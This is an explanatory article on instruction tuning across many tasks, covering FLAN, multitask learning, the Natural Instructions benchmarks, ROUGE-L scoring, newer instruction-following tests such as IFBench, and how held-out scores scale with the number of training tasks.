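# Instruction tuning on many tasks, and whether joint training makes hard tasks easier to learn

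## What instruction tuning on many tasks is, and four ways a task can be hard

Instruction tuning trains a language model, a program that generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, to carry out requests written in plain language. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on many tasks at once, such as translating sentences, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether a review is favourable. Each task comes with written instructions. Developers hope the model will then also follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on.

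In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) instruction-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. They drew the tasks from 62 text datasets and named the result FLAN. They then compared FLAN with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on 25 datasets of kinds absent from FLAN's instruction tuning. FLAN scored higher on 20 of them when both models were given only a request and no solved examples. Training on many tasks can also make a model better or worse at the tasks it was trained on.

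### How a language model learns

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. The text needs no labels, because the next word is the right answer. FLAN's base model learned from a collection of about 2.5 trillion word pieces from web pages, dialogue and Wikipedia. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) warn in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, that there are limits to what one can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word. For instance, a question on a web page often comes before another question, so a likely continuation of a request is not always an answer to it.

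The training loss measures how badly the model's predictions fit the training data. For an input $x$ with correct output $y$, the usual loss is $-\log p(y \mid x)$, where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Abu-Mostafa (1995), in a *Scientific American* article called *Machines That Learn from Hints*, compared the parameters to the knobs and dials of a machine. At each step, calculus shows which way to turn every knob so that the loss falls, and the algorithm turns each one slightly. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the rule is

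$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

Fine-tuning applies the same training procedure to the pre-trained parameters, using a smaller, more specific set of examples. FLAN's fine-tuning took 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number in pre-training.

### From a dataset to an instruction

A task is a mapping from inputs to correct outputs, with its own examples and its own way of scoring answers. Writing thousands of examples for each of many tasks would be expensive, so Wei and colleagues reused datasets that other researchers had published. A typical one for sentiment holds film reviews, each with a label of 1 (favourable) or 0 (unfavourable). To convert it, a person writes a template, which is an instruction with a gap for the review, and a program fills the gap from each row and replaces the number with a word. Here is an invented row, converted in FLAN's manner:

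| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Original row | "The plot drags, but I would happily watch these two actors again." Label: 1 |
| Instruction | Is the sentiment of this movie review positive or negative? |
| Input | The plot drags, but I would happily watch these two actors again. |
| Allowed answers | positive; negative |
| Output | positive |

The model receives the instruction, the review and the allowed answers as one piece of text, and training raises the probability of the output "positive". The score on this task is the share of new reviews that the model labels correctly. The input lists the allowed answers because a model that answers in free text can spread its probability over many ways of saying the same thing, which distorts a comparison between "yes" and "no".

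Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging whether a review is positive or negative.

The task mixture is the set of tasks that a model trains on together, with the share of training that each receives. If task $k$ has loss $L_k$ and share $w_k$, gradient descent works on the weighted sum

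$$L_{\text{mix}}(\theta) = \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta).$$

Researchers choose what share of the training mix each dataset gets. FLAN's datasets differed greatly in size, and sampling in proportion to size would have left little room for the smaller ones. Wei and colleagues therefore gave a dataset no extra weight for examples beyond the first 3,000.

### Held-in and held-out tasks

A held-in task is part of the training mixture, and researchers test it on examples that the model did not train on. A held-out task is absent from the mixture and used only for testing. Holding out one sentiment dataset is a weak test of performance on new tasks if three other sentiment datasets remain in the mixture. Wei and colleagues sorted their datasets into twelve clusters by task type and counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from its cluster. This required a separate FLAN model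 for each cluster they tested.

Sentiment shows what such a test can reveal. On SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, the base model scored 51.0% from a request alone, about the level of a coin toss. The FLAN model that had trained on no sentiment data averaged 92.6%. But the base model reached 92.3% without any fine-tuning once its input included five solved examples. Most of the ability was already there, and on this dataset instruction tuning mainly made it available on request. (The comparison somewhat favours FLAN, since the base model worked from prompts that other researchers had optimised for GPT-3.)

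One question is how far results on held-out tasks, which are not in the training mixture, depend on the number and variety of the training tasks. Benchmarks such as Super-NaturalInstructions, a large public collection of tasks with written instructions, exist to measure this. Another is how a larger mixture affects any single held-in task, which is part of the mixture, compared with single-task training, where the model trains on that task alone. The most striking version of this second question is whether joint training, where one model trains on several tasks at once, can make a task learnable when single-task training fails.

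Training on a mixture could improve results on new tasks while lowering accuracy on some task in the mixture, so an answer about new tasks may not hold for the training tasks. The gradient of $L_{\text{mix}}$ is the weighted sum of the tasks' gradients, which makes every step a compromise among them. These gradients can reinforce each other when tasks share part of their solution, but when they conflict, progress on one task makes the model worse at another, which is called interference.

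### From hints to text-to-text models

Joint training is much older than language models. Yaser Abu-Mostafa proposed in *Learning from hints in neural networks* (1990) that a network should learn from known facts about a function as well as from examples of it. *A Method for Learning from Hints* (Abu-Mostafa, 1992) defined a hint as any property that the target function $f$ is known to have. For example, if $f$ is odd, so that $f(-x) = -f(x)$, then a network computing $g$ incurs an extra error of $(g(x) + g(-x))^2$, and training alternates between batches of this hint and batches of ordinary examples. Other hints took the form of a second function for the network to learn, chosen because it was useful for computing the main one. Rich Caruana extended this to related tasks in general. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), he gave one network a separate output for each task and let all the outputs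 draw on the same hidden layer, the intermediate values that a network computes between input and answer. He argued that a network trained from scratch on a single, very difficult task is unlikely to learn it well, and may learn it more easily together with other tasks.

In Caruana's networks, a new task needed a new output, with new connections to train. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) removed that requirement in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* by treating every task as text in and text out. Their model, T5, receives "translate English to German: That is good." and learns to produce "Das ist gut."; for a classification task, it produces the label as a word. Every task uses the same model, loss and training procedure, and only a short prefix identifies the task. But a fixed prefix has no meaning to the model if its task was never in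 training. Wei and colleagues replaced the prefix with instructions in ordinary sentences, so a person can describe a new task in words the model has already learned. This made it possible to test a model on a task without giving it any training examples of that task.

### Four senses of "hard"

Caruana's argument was about difficult tasks, but a task can be difficult in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

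A task can be hard because it needs many examples. Abu-Mostafa gives the case of recognising a face from any angle. A network that starts with no knowledge of faces needs pictures from many angles, because a few views leave too many possibilities open. A hint that faces are symmetrical lets it generalise from fewer pictures. The difficulty is a lack of information, so anything that supplies it can take the place of more examples.

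Other tasks need many training steps even when the examples contain all the information required. The standard example is parity, where the task is to say whether a fixed but unknown subset of the bits in a string of length $n$ contains an even or an odd number of ones. Each labelled string gives one equation about the subset, and slightly more than $n$ random strings are usually enough for an algorithm that solves the equations directly. Gradient descent does much worse. If the bits are random, both answers remain equally likely even when all but one of the relevant bits are known, so a network that has found most of the subset may do no better than one that has found none of it. The slope of the loss therefore gives little guidance. Typically, the error hardly falls for a long stretch, called a loss plateau, and then drops suddenly.

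Some tasks are hard because they need a large model. Wei and colleagues applied instruction tuning to models of five sizes, from 422 million to 137 billion parameters, and tested them on held-out tasks. The two largest models, with 68 and 137 billion parameters, improved substantially, while those with 8 billion or fewer got worse. They suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. The size threshold is not general, since they also cite Sanh and colleagues, who used a similar method to improve an 11-billion-parameter model's results on new tasks.

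The last kind of difficulty belongs to reinforcement learning, which Mueller and Gao (2026), in *Post-training*, describe as learning from experience rather than by copying training data. The model produces its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A task is hard in this sense if the model never produces a correct answer to reward. Take a programming problem that gives credit only for passing every test, and a model with a one-in-a-million chance of solving it on each attempt. In a round of 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

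$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{64} \approx 0.000064,$$

or about 1 in 16,000. In nearly every round all the attempts score zero, and the scores contain nothing to learn from. The same problem might be easy to learn from a few written solutions, because ordinary fine-tuning supplies the correct answer instead of waiting for the model to find it.

Caruana's own results come largely from small networks trained from scratch, and they mostly concern tasks that need many examples. In one experiment, a network learned to steer a simulated vehicle from a single line of road image. When Caruana added eight tasks, such as locating the edges of the road, the steering error fell to 0.058, from 0.069 for the best network trained on steering alone. Both networks trained on the same images, and the only addition was the labels for the eight other tasks. The advantage disappeared when Caruana shuffled those labels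 among the images, so the gain came from the information in the labels and not from a side effect of having more outputs.

In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana constructed a case where labels for one task act as extra examples for another. Let $F$ be a feature that is hard to learn, such as a parity, and let the two tasks be "$A$ or $F$" and "not-$A$ or $F$". When $A$ is true, "$A$ or $F$" is true regardless of $F$, so the example gives no information about $F$. The other task likewise gives no information about $F$ when $A$ is false. A network that trains on both tasks gets information about $F$ from every example. Caruana also described what he called eavesdropping, in which a network learns a feature from a task where it is easy to learn and uses it for a task where it is hard to learn.

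This work gives some evidence that harder tasks gain more. Caruana trained networks to predict what a robot would sense after moving 1, 2, 4 or 8 metres. Joint training on all four distances cut the error at 8 metres from 0.183 to 0.165, while the error at 1 metre rose from 0.074 to 0.076, which was not statistically significant. He conjectured that joint training may help hard tasks most, possibly at the expense of easy ones, because hard tasks have more room to improve. Four distances on one robot are weak evidence for a general rule. Caruana says less about training steps, noting only that jointly trained networks usually needed fewer passes through the data. The networks trained on one task alone also learned to steer and to predict at 8 metres, but less accurately. A stronger result would be a task that a network fails to learn alone but learns when trained jointly with others, and researchers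 have since looked for this directly in joint-training experiments.

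## How the Natural Instructions benchmarks test new tasks

FLAN has only twelve task clusters, which makes it hard to vary the training tasks and still hold out a wide range of test tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions has 1,616 tasks of 76 types, and every task in its test set belongs to a type that is absent from training. It grew out of Natural Instructions, a set of 61 tasks that already had long written definitions.

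### From 61 tasks to 1,616

Researchers who build a language dataset often hire crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and write detailed instructions for them. Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, reused such instructions to make Natural Instructions. They obtained the instructions and raw data behind nine datasets, mostly about question answering, and divided each job into the steps the crowdworkers had carried out. QASC, a science dataset, yielded six tasks, including writing a fact, combining facts, writing a question, answering it, and writing a wrong answer. The nine datasets yielded 61 tasks with 193,000 instances in total, each an input with its correct output.

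The original instructions were written by different people for different purposes, so Mishra and colleagues rewrote them all to one schema. The longest field is usually the definition, which explains how to get from input to output. Other fields hold a title, a one-sentence prompt, things to avoid, points to emphasise, and positive and negative examples with reasons. To check that the rewritten instructions were usable, they asked people to answer 240 instances from 12 of the tasks, and more than 96% of the answers were correct. They capped each task at 6,500 instances to keep any task from greatly outweighing the others.

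Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, kept the cap and simplified the schema. The definition now also covers what to avoid and what to emphasise, and the title and prompt are gone. Here is one of the test tasks, with its definition paraphrased:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Given an action and a tool for doing it, name a tool for a second action. |
| Positive example | Input: "eat: fork. cook: ?" Output: "pan". A pan is something to cook with. |
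| Negative example | Input: "dig: shovel. wash: ?" Output: "sink". This is wrong, because a sink is not a tool for washing. |
| Instance to solve | "cut: knife. wash: ?" |
| Accepted outputs | soap; washcloth; detergent; rag |

On average a definition has 57 words, and a task has 2.8 positive and 2.4 negative examples.

The tasks came from 88 contributors, who either answered a public call or were students on a course at Arizona State University. They adapted existing datasets, took intermediate steps from crowdsourcing jobs, or invented simple tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each submission was automatically checked for faults such as duplicate instances and badly unbalanced labels. One or two other contributors then reviewed the instructions for clarity, usually over four to six rounds. For the English tasks, three crowdworkers also commented on the wording. Wang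 and colleagues skipped this step for other languages because qualified crowdworkers were hard to find.

The collection has about five million instances in 55 languages. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it is lopsided, because 1,040 of the 1,616 tasks are in English and most tasks call for short answers.

### Separating the test tasks from the training tasks

Wang and colleagues made the split in four steps.

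1. They chose twelve whole categories by hand, containing 154 tasks, and reserved them for testing. Six consist mainly of classification tasks or tasks with very short answers, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a passage answers a question. The other six ask for longer output, such as a title for a document or a corrected sentence.
2. They divided the test tasks into an English track of 119 tasks and a cross-lingual track of 35 tasks in other languages.
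3. They removed from training any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 training tasks for the English track and 1,271 for the cross-lingual track.
4. They drew at most 100 instances from each test task, which gave 15,310 in all.

The third step matters because contributors often made several tasks from one dataset. Winogrande, a set of sentences with an ambiguous reference to resolve, is the source of test tasks in two categories. If another task based on Winogrande stayed in training, a model could be trained and tested on the same sentences, and its score would partly reflect memorization.

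### Scoring free text with ROUGE-L

Some studies score a classification task by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers and taking the highest, so the model cannot give an invalid answer. Wang and colleagues thought it more realistic to let the model write freely, so they needed one score that works for both single words and whole sentences. They chose ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the model's text matches the reference answer in the same order.

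Let $L$ be the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the output has $m$ words and the reference has $n$, precision is $P = L/m$, recall is $R = L/n$, and the score combines them:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

One test task is to turn data about restaurants into sentences, and one of its reference answers is the nine-word sentence "Aromi is an English restaurant in the city centre". If a model writes "Aromi is a restaurant in the city centre", seven of its eight words match the reference, so it scores $14/17 \approx 0.82$. If it writes "Aromi is an Italian restaurant in the city centre", eight of its nine words match, so it scores $16/18 \approx 0.89$. The second answer scores higher even though it states a false fact and the first is only incomplete.

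This weakness disappears when the right answer and the model's answer are both one word. The score is then 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is the same as accuracy. Published scores use a scale from 0 to 100.

### What the models scored

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a text-to-text model, on the training tasks to make Tk-Instruct, and made a multilingual version, mTk-Instruct, in the same way. The comparison also included GPT-3, InstructGPT, T0 and T5-LM. InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human preferences. T0 is another fine-tuned T5, and T5-LM is T5 with extra training in next-word prediction but none on instructions.

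Every model received the task definition and two positive examples before each test input. To estimate what was achievable, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on the test tasks, with 1,000 separate instances from each. As a lower baseline, they used two rules that involve no learning: copying the input and copying the output of a randomly chosen example.

| Method | Parameters | English tasks | Other languages |
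|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | none | 14.2 | 5.4 |
| Copy an example's output | none | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5-LM | 11 billion | 30.2 | not reported |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 | not reported |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Tk-Instruct (English), mTk-Instruct (other languages) | 11 and 13 billion | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the test tasks | 11 and 13 billion | 74.3 | 94.0 |

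On the English track, instruction tuning closed

$$\frac{62.0 - 30.2}{74.3 - 30.2} = \frac{31.8}{44.1} \approx 72\%$$

of the gap between T5-LM and the model trained on the test tasks themselves. For tasks of types that Tk-Instruct had never trained on, this is a large share. (The same paper reports that scores keep rising as the number of training tasks grows.)

But T5-LM started from a very low score, only 1.7 points above the rule of copying an example's output, so it could hardly do the tasks in the form it received them. Some of the 72% may come from learning to answer in the benchmark's format, which is a smaller achievement than learning to do new kinds of task. T0's result also suggests that format matters. T0 was the same size as Tk-Instruct and had also trained on many tasks, but it scored only 2.1 points more than T5-LM. Wang and colleagues suspect that its training prompts looked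 too different from their instructions.

Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, give a more direct example of how much format can matter. They instruction-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model and tested the effect of making ordinary dialogue 0.5% of the training mixture. With no solved examples in the input, the model's score on word analogies, a test category in Super-NaturalInstructions, fell from 17.2 to 10.4. With five solved examples, it stayed almost the same, at 57.5 against 57.8. Iyer and colleagues read the outputs and found that the dialogue had made the model worse at producing answers in the required form. They warn that a low score on one category doesn't show which ability is missing.

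Tk-Instruct's lead of 9.9 points over InstructGPT needs some caution. Tk-Instruct had been trained on the benchmark's layout, which probably helped it. InstructGPT may have had the advantage of training on some of the test tasks. Wang and colleagues could not rule this out because OpenAI had not published its training data. They also ran GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 instances of each English task to save money. Even so, Tk-Instruct led InstructGPT in every category with one-sixteenth of the parameters.

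### How well the score measures ability

In the other languages, GPT-3 scored 51.3, one point above the 50.3 scored by copying an example's output. Most of the 35 tasks on this track offer a choice between two answers about cause and effect, and Wang and colleagues balanced the labels, so copying a random example is right about half the time. GPT-3's score is therefore hardly evidence of any ability on these tasks.

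The copying rule also changes how mTk-Instruct's result looks. Its 66.1 is higher than Tk-Instruct's 62.0 in English. But if 0% means the copying score and 100% means the score of the model trained on the test tasks, then Tk-Instruct reached

$$\frac{62.0 - 28.5}{74.3 - 28.5} \approx 73\%$$

and mTk-Instruct only

$$\frac{66.1 - 50.3}{94.0 - 50.3} \approx 36\%.$$

Copying causes a different problem in tasks where the correct output resembles the input. One task asks the model to tidy up spoken questions, such as "Why was uh where was the Rhine regulated with an upper canal?" The reference answer drops the first three words. A model that returns the question unchanged produces twelve words, nine of which match the nine-word reference, so its ROUGE-L score is $18/21 \approx 0.86$. Wang and colleagues name rewriting and error correction as tasks where ROUGE-L may not measure quality well. Only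 about a dozen of the 119 English tasks are of these kinds, so their effect on the average is limited, and copying the input scores only 14.2 out of 100 over the whole English track.

Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE-L mainly by comparing it with human judgement. For ten instances from each of 60 English tasks, crowdworkers saw the model's answer beside the reference answer and could prefer one or call it a tie. They rated Tk-Instruct's answer at least as good as the reference in 77% of cases. Across the methods tested, the human ratings and ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.998, where the maximum is 1. For categories that consist mostly of classification, ROUGE-L also had a correlation of 0.970 with accuracy.

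These checks are good evidence that ROUGE-L ranks models correctly on the overall average. They are much weaker evidence about any single task, because the 0.998 correlation was computed from averages for a handful of methods. An unusually high score on one rewriting task could still result from copying.

### Where to draw the line around "unseen"

Even a perfect metric would not show how new the test tasks are. Mishra and colleagues tried four ways of holding out tasks from the original 61. They fine-tuned BART, a 140-million-parameter model, on the remaining tasks each time and compared it with GPT-3, which they did not fine-tune. The scores are again ROUGE-L.

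| Held out from training | BART without instructions | BART with instructions | GPT-3 with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 random tasks, two from each category | 13 | 32 | 24 |
| Every task that involves writing questions | 6 | 17 | 33 |
| Every task from the QASC dataset | 37 | 51 | 22 |
| Only the task of writing QASC questions | 20 | 56 | 33 |

The test tasks differ from row to row, so a lower score could mean harder tasks. GPT-3 is a rough control because its parameters were the same throughout. It scored 33 both on question writing in general and on QASC question writing. BART scored 56 on the QASC task after training on other question-writing tasks, but 17 on question writing after training on none. Much of the 56 therefore seems to come from training on tasks similar to the test task.

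Holding out whole categories, as Super-NaturalInstructions does, is a stricter test, but someone has to decide what the categories are. Take COPA, a dataset about choosing the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In FLAN it belongs to commonsense reasoning, in T0's scheme to sentence completion, and in Super-NaturalInstructions to cause and effect. Holding out "COPA's category" thus removes different training data in each case. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, the paper that introduced T0, call the sorting of language tasks "fuzzy". (Its first author is Victor Sanh, so other papers cite it as Sanh and colleagues.)

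Researchers have decided case by case how to handle training tasks that closely resemble a test task. When Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on entailment (judging whether one sentence follows from another), they also removed paraphrase tasks from its training because they considered the two too similar. Webson and colleagues held out sentence completion along with entailment for much the same reason. They held out four task types at once, so they could test all four with a single model. Their prompts came from a public pool of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Contributors wrote these with a tool that Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe in *PromptSource*.

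Categories can also be too broad to show how similar tasks are. Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CrossFit*, divided 160 tasks into training and test sets in eight ways. Unlike the other tests, theirs lets the model fine-tune on a few labelled examples of each test task. The score is the average relative gain from training on other tasks first, so a rise from 50 to 70 on one task (+40%) and a fall from 40 to 30 on another (−25%) average out at +7.5%. On ten held-out classification tasks, the gain was 11.7% after training on 45 other classification tasks and 11.9% after training on 45 non-classification tasks. Training on the same category brought no extra benefit here, although it appears to have mattered a great deal for question writing in Natural Instructions.

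Iyer and colleagues combined eight collections, including Super-NaturalInstructions, FLAN's datasets and PromptSource, into 1,991 tasks. They measured performance on three kinds of test, ordered here from least to most similar to the training data: tasks from categories absent from training, new tasks from categories the model had trained on, and new examples of the training tasks. They also looked for text shared between training and test tasks, and inspected by hand the roughly 14,000 pairs in which more than 1% of the test task's examples had a run of 13 word pieces in common with the training task.

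| Study | Size of collection | What stays out of training | What the model receives for a test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | 61 tasks | Single tasks, source datasets or categories, in separate experiments | Full instructions, including examples |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,616 tasks | Twelve categories, and tasks with the same sources | A definition and two examples |
| Ye and colleagues | 160 tasks | Eight different divisions | 16 labelled examples per class, or 32 in all, for fine-tuning |
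| Wei and colleagues | 62 datasets | One cluster at a time, and some close neighbours | An instruction, with solved examples in some tests |
| Webson and colleagues | 62 datasets | Four task types at once | A prompt without examples |
| Iyer and colleagues | 1,991 tasks | Whole categories, single tasks or single examples | Instructions with no examples or five |

Testing at all three distances is the most informative design for studying task mixtures, because one training run gives results for both held-in and held-out tasks. A single average over "unseen tasks" may not show which distances it covers.

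### Tests of unseen instructions in 2025 and 2026

The main tests of instruction following now hold out constraints on the answer rather than whole tasks. They add these constraints to ordinary requests, such as writing a summary. The best-known test, IFEval, has 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint, such as a word limit or a required keyword. A short program checks each constraint, so IFEval doesn't need a measure like ROUGE-L.

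By mid-2025 IFEval had become too easy. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that many leading models scored above 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters, and argued that developers had fitted their models to its 25 constraint types. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. One constraint requires the answer to contain two statements for every question. They attached the constraints to previously unpublished requests from real users, and annotators checked that each constraint suited its request. They also wrote 29 different constraints for training.

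Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval but 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, but they also chose constraints because they were challenging, so the lower scores reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

One of their experiments separates the two better. They trained models by reinforcement learning on familiar constraints but tested them with different numbers. For example, the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. These models scored consistently lower than models trained on the test range, so a constraint can be partly new even when its wording is the same.

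Scores on IFBench have since risen considerably. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Models have clearly become better at meeting these 58 constraints. It is harder to tell whether they are equally good at constraints they haven't seen, because Pyatkin and colleagues published the constraints together with the programs that check them. Developers can now train on these constraints or close copies, and IFBench would then no longer be a held-out test.

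Researchers use several tests side by side. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) both report results on IFEval, IFBench and FollowBench. FollowBench adds constraints level by level and uses a language model to judge answers that a program can't check. InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 questions about whether the answer meets each requirement. *LIFT* (2026) adds requirements about what an answer must contain and constraints that apply to only part of the response. It also provides training data and the code to generate more.

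None of these tests replaces Super-NaturalInstructions for studying how a task mixture affects new tasks. Adding an odd rule to a summarising task doesn't make it a new kind of task, and a model that scores 83% on IFBench has almost certainly trained on summaries. To test a new kind of task, researchers need to control the training mixture, which they can do by fine-tuning a model on a known set of tasks and varying how many it contains.

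## How results on new tasks change with the number of training tasks

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups each fine-tuned copies of a single model on task sets of different sizes and compared the copies' scores on held-out tasks. The average score nearly always rose with the number of training tasks, but each extra task added less than the one before. The models are far behind current ones, but the results are still useful because the researchers knew what was in each training mixture and kept the test tasks out of it.

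### The first experiments, with dozens of datasets

Wei and colleagues kept three of FLAN's clusters for testing: entailment, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering, in which the model answers from memory. They dropped two clusters that were too similar to these and added the other seven to the training data one at a time, starting with the one that had the most datasets. The average score on the test clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference, and showed no sign of levelling off by the seventh cluster.

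Sentiment data may still be useful. Each cluster was added to the mixture at only one point, and a cluster may add little because the model has already learned the same thing from earlier ones. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show which cluster contributes most.

Each step added both a new kind of task and several new datasets. To separate the two effects, another experiment kept all seven clusters and compared training on one dataset from each with training on up to four. The larger set improved the average by almost 10%, so adding datasets helped even when the kinds of task stayed the same.

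Webson and colleagues trained versions of T0 on 39, 49 and 55 datasets and tested each on five entailment datasets, using several differently worded prompts for each dataset. The median score over the prompts rose on all five datasets each time the number of training datasets increased. The gap between better and worse prompts narrowed on only one of the five after the first increase and on two after the second, so training on more datasets didn't reliably make the model less sensitive to wording.

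The 16 extra datasets came from the tests used for GPT-3 and from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, not from a random sample. They added sentence completion, which Webson and colleagues had at first held out because it was too close to entailment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on a task close to the test.

### What a doubling of the tasks buys

With 757 English training tasks, Wang and colleagues could draw random sets of very different sizes. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter T5 on each set and tested it on the 119 held-out English tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. The score grew log-linearly, which means that each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. If $N$ is the number of training tasks and $S$ the average ROUGE-L score, then

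$$S(N) \approx a + b \log_2 N,$$

where $b$ is the gain from one doubling. The model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and 54.3 with all 757, which gives

$$b \approx \frac{54.3 - 48.4}{\log_2(757/128)} = \frac{5.9}{2.56} \approx 2.3.$$

Each doubling thus added roughly 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, but required twice as many new tasks as the last. Going from 128 tasks to 256 adds about 0.018 points per new task, while going from 757 to 1,514 would add about 0.003. The 11-billion-parameter T5 scored 62.0 after training on the same 757 tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model would need more than three further doublings, to about 7,700 tasks, to match that score by adding tasks alone. That is nearly five times as many tasks as the benchmark contains, and the trend may not continue that far.

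Training on more tasks can also make up for a smaller model. T5-large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128. The extra tasks only have to be written once, whereas a larger model needs more compute every time someone uses it.

More examples of the same tasks were worth much less. When Wang and colleagues varied the number of instances per task, the score on held-out tasks stopped improving at about 64. For 757 tasks that makes some 48,000 examples, about 1% of the five million in the collection. They warn that many more would lengthen training and risk overfitting to the training tasks. (This limit applies to new tasks. A model may well need more than 64 examples to do a training task itself as well as possible.)

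### Beyond a thousand tasks

In the OPT-IML experiments, Iyer and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 1,531 tasks. They chose the tasks at random, and each set contained all the smaller sets. They trained every model for 2,000 steps. The table shows the models' average scores by category, first for four categories absent from training and then for new tasks from categories that could appear in training. The scores are mostly ROUGE-L, with some accuracies mixed in.

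| Training tasks | New categories, no solved examples | New categories, five examples | Familiar categories, no solved examples | Familiar categories, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34.4 | 61.3 | 14.9 | 31.3 |
| 64 | 40.0 | 65.3 | 21.1 | 34.7 |
| 256 | 46.1 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 31.4 |
| 1,024 | 53.5 | 72.7 | 37.1 | 44.2 |
| 1,531 | 54.5 | 70.7 | 37.3 | 44.8 |

Each of the six doublings from 16 to 1,024 training tasks raised scores on new task categories by about 3.2 points without solved examples and 1.9 points with five. The last increase, beyond 1,024 tasks, raised scores by only 1.0 point without examples and lowered them by 2.0 points with five.

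The results are only weak evidence of a ceiling at about 1,000 tasks. Going from 1,024 to 1,531 tasks is little more than half a doubling, so it would add only 1.9 points without examples and 1.1 with them if the earlier trend continued. Each figure comes from a single score per category, and chance could account for differences this small. The slowdown is clearer when the model receives five examples, because in that setting the gain per doubling had already halved after 256 tasks.

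Learning how to answer probably accounts for a good deal of the larger gains without examples. On cause and effect, one of the new categories, the score rose from 17.1 to 62.1 without examples, but only from 50.3 to 59.6 with five examples. Much of this category is two-way choices from COPA, so guessing should score well above 17.1. Without examples, the model trained on 16 tasks seems to have often failed to give a usable answer, and five solved examples mostly fixed that.

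Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, is the largest of these early cases. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), it was fine-tuned on 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets in 146 categories and outperformed the original PaLM by 9.4% on average. This compares a model fine-tuned on all the tasks with one fine-tuned on none, so it doesn't show how performance changed as tasks were added. The training data also included worked reasoning, which may account for part of the improvement. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tests smaller T5 models trained on 8 to 1,873 tasks and reports that performance on held-out tasks benefits from adding hundreds of training tasks. It cautions against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to their variety and quality.

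### Why the curves differ

| Study | Model | Training tasks | How the set grew | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | FLAN, 137 billion | One to seven clusters | Largest cluster first | 30,000 steps each time |
| Webson and colleagues | T0, 11 billion | 39 to 55 datasets | Two chosen groups of datasets | Same training settings |
| Wang and colleagues | T5, 3 billion | Up to 757 tasks | Random tasks | More examples with more tasks |
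| Iyer and colleagues | OPT, 30 billion | 16 to 1,531 tasks | Random tasks, in nested sets | 2,000 steps each time |

The order in which tasks are added to the mixture can change the shape of the curve. In a second experiment, Iyer and colleagues added whole categories, largest first, until all 93 were included. Both experiments end with the same model, which has an overall average of 44.7 without solved examples. The average rose to that score from 28.7 in the first experiment but from 42.2 in the second, because the four largest categories alone contain 673 tasks, so the second curve starts where the first is already flattening. FLAN also added its clusters largest first.

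Even the nearly flat curve averages over large changes on individual tests, because new training tasks can raise some scores and lower others. Between 4 and 93 categories, the score on grammar correction rose from 65.6 to 85.4, while the score on word analogies fell from 32.5 to 13.5.

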